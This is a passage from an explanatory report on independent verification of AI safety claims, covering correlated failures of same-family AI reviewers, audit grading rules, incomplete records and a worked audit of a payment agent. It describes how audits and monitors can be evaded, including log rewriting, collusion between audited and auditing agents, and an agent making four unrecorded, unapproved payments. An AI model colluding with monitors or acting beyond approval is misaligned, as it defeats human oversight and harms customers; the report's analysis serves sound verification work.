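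The technology scale is included because AI systems built from the same parts fail together. Suppose an auditor's AI reviewers share the agent's model family and tool software. The shared model family makes them all miss a falsehood 3 percent of the time, and the shared software does so 2 percent of the time. The chance of at least one shared failure is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9 percent. Suppose each reviewer otherwise misses 5 percent of falsehoods independently. One reviewer then misses 9.7 percent, two together miss 5.2 percent, and ten together still miss 4.9 percent. Two reviewers that each missed 9.7 percent but shared no source of failure would together miss 0.9 percent.

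It is uncertain whether real panels hit such a floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that data on pairs of reviewers cannot settle the question. In another model that fits the same data, some falsehoods are harder to spot than others, and panels keep improving as they grow.

### Where the 5.9 percent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit finds and reports 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. This audit has grades of 1, 0 and 1. The company's own audit team uses a second agent, from the same model family as the audited agent, to read the provider's logs.

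The calculation starts with a fault that the audited agent has already missed. Each agent misses 10 percent of faults, and 90 percent of those misses have a shared cause, so the second agent has a 9.9 percent chance of catching the fault. The team reports 60 percent of what the agent catches, which makes the chance that the fault is both caught and reported 5.9 percent. This figure applies to a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and to a duplicate invoice. The chance is zero for an operator who rewrites the log and for secret cooperation between the two agents, on the assumption that provider logs hold no usable trace of either.

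Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90 and 60 percent themselves rather than observing them in an audit, and the 5.9 ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 as they vary the two inputs. The model also leaves out what the human auditors would find on their own, so the figure describes what a second AI agent adds. An internal team that wrote to the bank could do much better.

### Testing the weakest-link rule

Taking the lowest grade makes sense because a dishonest producer can choose where to cheat. An auditor under the company's control may sign a false opinion however good the evidence is, and altered evidence can mislead a fully independent auditor. Averaging could hide such a weakness, since an audit with grades of 3, 3 and 0 would get a 2.

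Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades. For each combination, they calculated the chance of finding and reporting each of the four faults, and took the lowest chance as the audit's real worth. The average of the grades overstated that worth in 92 percent of combinations. The lowest grade overstated it in 27 percent and understated it in 23 percent, while multiplying the three grades overstated it in 16 percent and understated it in 34 percent. All three rules ranked the audits by worth about equally well.

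Individual audits show where the order goes wrong.

| Audit | Auditor, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Lowest chance across the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm using the company's model family | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor reading provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team with different technology and attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
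| Outside firm with different technology and attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

The internal team has a lower grade than the proposed minimum but finds more. The regulator's auditor has the same grade as the internal team but finds nothing in the worst case. This happens because a 1 on one scale is not necessarily as bad as a 1 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they describe their minimum grades as placeholders.

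This test uses the same chosen inputs as the 5.9 percent figure, and one of them looks much too optimistic for a dishonest producer. In the model, an outside firm hired and paid by the company reports 90 percent of what it finds. The Gujarat pollution auditors who worked on those terms reported only about one violation in eight. At that rate, the figure for the last audit in the table would fall from 77.3 percent to about 10 percent. The internal team's advantage also depends on managers letting it report 60 percent of its findings. If the managers ordered the lie, the team's low grade would be justified.

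### What a sound record covers

An audit could score 3 on every scale and still rest on records that cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with measurements from Certisyn, a verification company that checked the content of 3,413 public web addresses for changes. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. At 74 addresses the reading ended at exactly that size, and at 8 more the cut-off data exceeded it once decompressed. Certisyn excluded all 82. Each hash was correct for the part the software had read, and a signature or attestation on it would have been valid, but a change further down the page would have gone unnoticed.

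A check can miss changes even when it is based on a complete reading. Certisyn found 298 pages whose hash had changed, and 294 of them were exactly as long as before, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly all of the changes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander ask that every record a conclusion depends on come with a statement of whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. A record without this information can support conclusions only about the part observed. Because a dishonest producer can misstate it, the verifier should compare the stated population with an outside list, such as the bank's.

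A high coverage percentage also gives little assurance. If 10,000 of the example company's 10,400 runs (96 percent) have a second record, and the company knows which 400 don't, it can put every false entry in those 400.

### Choosing checks for the example company

The company's safety case depends on two barriers, the model's refusals and the managers' approvals. A verifier with little money should test those first, through channels the company does not control.

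| Question | Two people for three weeks | Ten people for six months add |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the released model comply with harmful requests? | 1,000 new requests through an anonymous customer account | A registered model hash, then an outsider's draw of 10,000 requests on a third party's attested machine, with an independent grader |
| Did a person approve every risky action? | The bank's own list of payments, compared with the trail in both directions | Login records, the model provider's list of calls, 300 random runs, and a bank that holds future payments until a manager confirms them |
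| Has the author left out a hazard? | The verifier's own list of hazards, then 60 deceptive emails | Specialists in payment fraud, earlier drafts, and interviews with the whole safety board |
| Does anyone know of a false record? | An outside address where staff can write in confidence | Private interviews with staff whom the verifier chooses, and a second team that repeats a tenth of the work |

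The number of emails needed depends on the success rate the verifier wants to detect. If 5 percent of deceptive emails get past both the model and the manager, 60 emails give about a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

The smaller team leaves out attestation, because the company owns the machine and could have chosen the test. It also leaves out a random sample of 300 runs, which would probably miss a handful of false approvals. Extra AI models to read the harness's log are cheap, but they would be a poor purchase with either budget because they all depend on the same log and tend to make the same mistakes.

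The checks possible with the larger budget would show which model took the final test and whether the model provider saw runs that the trail omits. They still would not show whether managers had read what they approved in the past, or whether the company had rehearsed the test privately.

### Writing the finding

The verifier has to state how far a reader can rely on the finding. Dykstra sets six conditions for acting responsibly on partial understanding: a bounded scope with stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, visible unknowns, something people can act on, and maintenance as the system changes.

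METR's published work contains examples of several of these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March and states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, METR warned that the redactions to its November study of Anthropic cover some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, a warning Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its May review of an Anthropic report, METR promised a further review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

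The two-person team's finding on the example company could begin by stating that it covers version 2.1 of the agent and its runs from 1 January to 30 June, and that two named verifiers made the checks over three weeks in September, at a customer's expense. The results would follow.

| Company's claim | Who checked it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies with 1.2 percent of harmful requests | The verifiers sent 1,000 new requests through an anonymous account | 45 harmful replies, or 4.5 percent (95 percent interval 3.4 to 6.0). The published rate does not hold for these requests. |
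| A person approved every risky action | The bank sent its list directly to the verifiers, who compared it with the trail | False. The trail omits 35 payments. Employees made 31 of them, but the agent made 4, each above the company's $10,000 threshold, and no approval exists for them. |
| A person stops harmful actions | The verifiers sent 60 deceptive emails, with the company's consent | 4 fraudulent payments passed both barriers. The company may have warned its managers, so the real rate could be higher. |
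| The safety board accepted the remaining risk on 14 May | The verifiers questioned three of the six members separately | The accounts agree that the meeting took place. None of the three remembers a discussion of deceptive emails. |

The verifiers conclude that the safety case does not support letting the agent make payments. Customers should switch off the payment tool, or have their bank confirm each payment directly with a manager. The verifiers do not conclude that the company lied, because a software fault could have dropped the four payments from the trail. The company declined to share its 1,000 test requests and its settings, so the verifiers cannot tell whether harder requests, different settings or a different model explain the higher compliance rate.

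Only the company's records show which version took its test, how many times the company ran the test, and whether managers read the payments they approved. Those records are also the only evidence of the files the agent deleted and of every run that involved neither a payment nor an outside party, so all of these points rest on the company's word.

**What would reopen the finding.** The verifiers will revise it if any of the following happens:

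- The company supplies its requests and settings, and the released model scores close to 1.2 percent on them.
- The bank corrects its list, or shows that an employee made the four payments.
- An insider produces a test log whose hash matches one that the company registered.
- The company changes the model, the approval screen or its definition of a risky action.
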